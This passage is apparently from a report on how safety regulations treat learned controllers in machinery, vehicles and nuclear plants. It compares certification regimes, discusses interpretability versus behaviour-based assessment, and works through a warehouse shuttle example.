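| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | Notified body for self-evolving safety functions | Asks for records of decisions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from the postponed dates | Manufacturer or notified body | Users must be able to interpret outputs |
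| UK nuclear licensing | Yes | ONR | Only as far as the safety case needs it |

The vehicle rules set requirements for what the whole system does on the road. Most of the plant rules depend on where the learned component sits, and are strict only if safety depends on that component. The rules differ because a car has no equivalent of a plant's simple trip, so its learned controller has to be part of the safety argument.

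Critics of judging a system by its behaviour object that assessors must rely on evidence the manufacturer chose, about a system that neither side fully understands. Japan's concerns and the American preference for repeatable tests are two responses to this problem. Repeatable tests would not resolve Japan's concerns, because a network can pass all of them and remain just as hard to investigate after a crash. Supporters of technology-neutral rules reply that requiring interpretability could exclude the system that crashes least.

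Limiting authority can also keep useful technology out. A camera with a neural network might recognise a worker lying beside a machine, whereas a light curtain would miss the worker because it detects only a broken beam. Strict separation also does not help where a process has no simple safe state. Myklebust and colleagues point out that current functional safety standards omit steps such as data preparation and retraining. This counts against the current standards but does not show that separation is wrong. On the evidence from plants so far, separation is easier to support, because engineers have long experience of how trips and relief valves fail.

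The warehouse shuttle from the previous section shows how much the rules can differ for one controller. Its learned speed program works behind a conventional guard on a private site. If the guard alone performs the safety function, the Machinery Regulation's special procedure for self-evolving safety functions does not apply to the program. If the developers remove the guard and let a controller that keeps learning enforce the speed limit, a notified body has to assess that controller. If the company puts a fully automated version on public roads in a country that applies Regulation No. 185, the company needs a type approval, an audited safety management system and a safety case for everything the shuttle does in traffic. The ten or so lines of speed control, though easy to read, would be a small part of that case.
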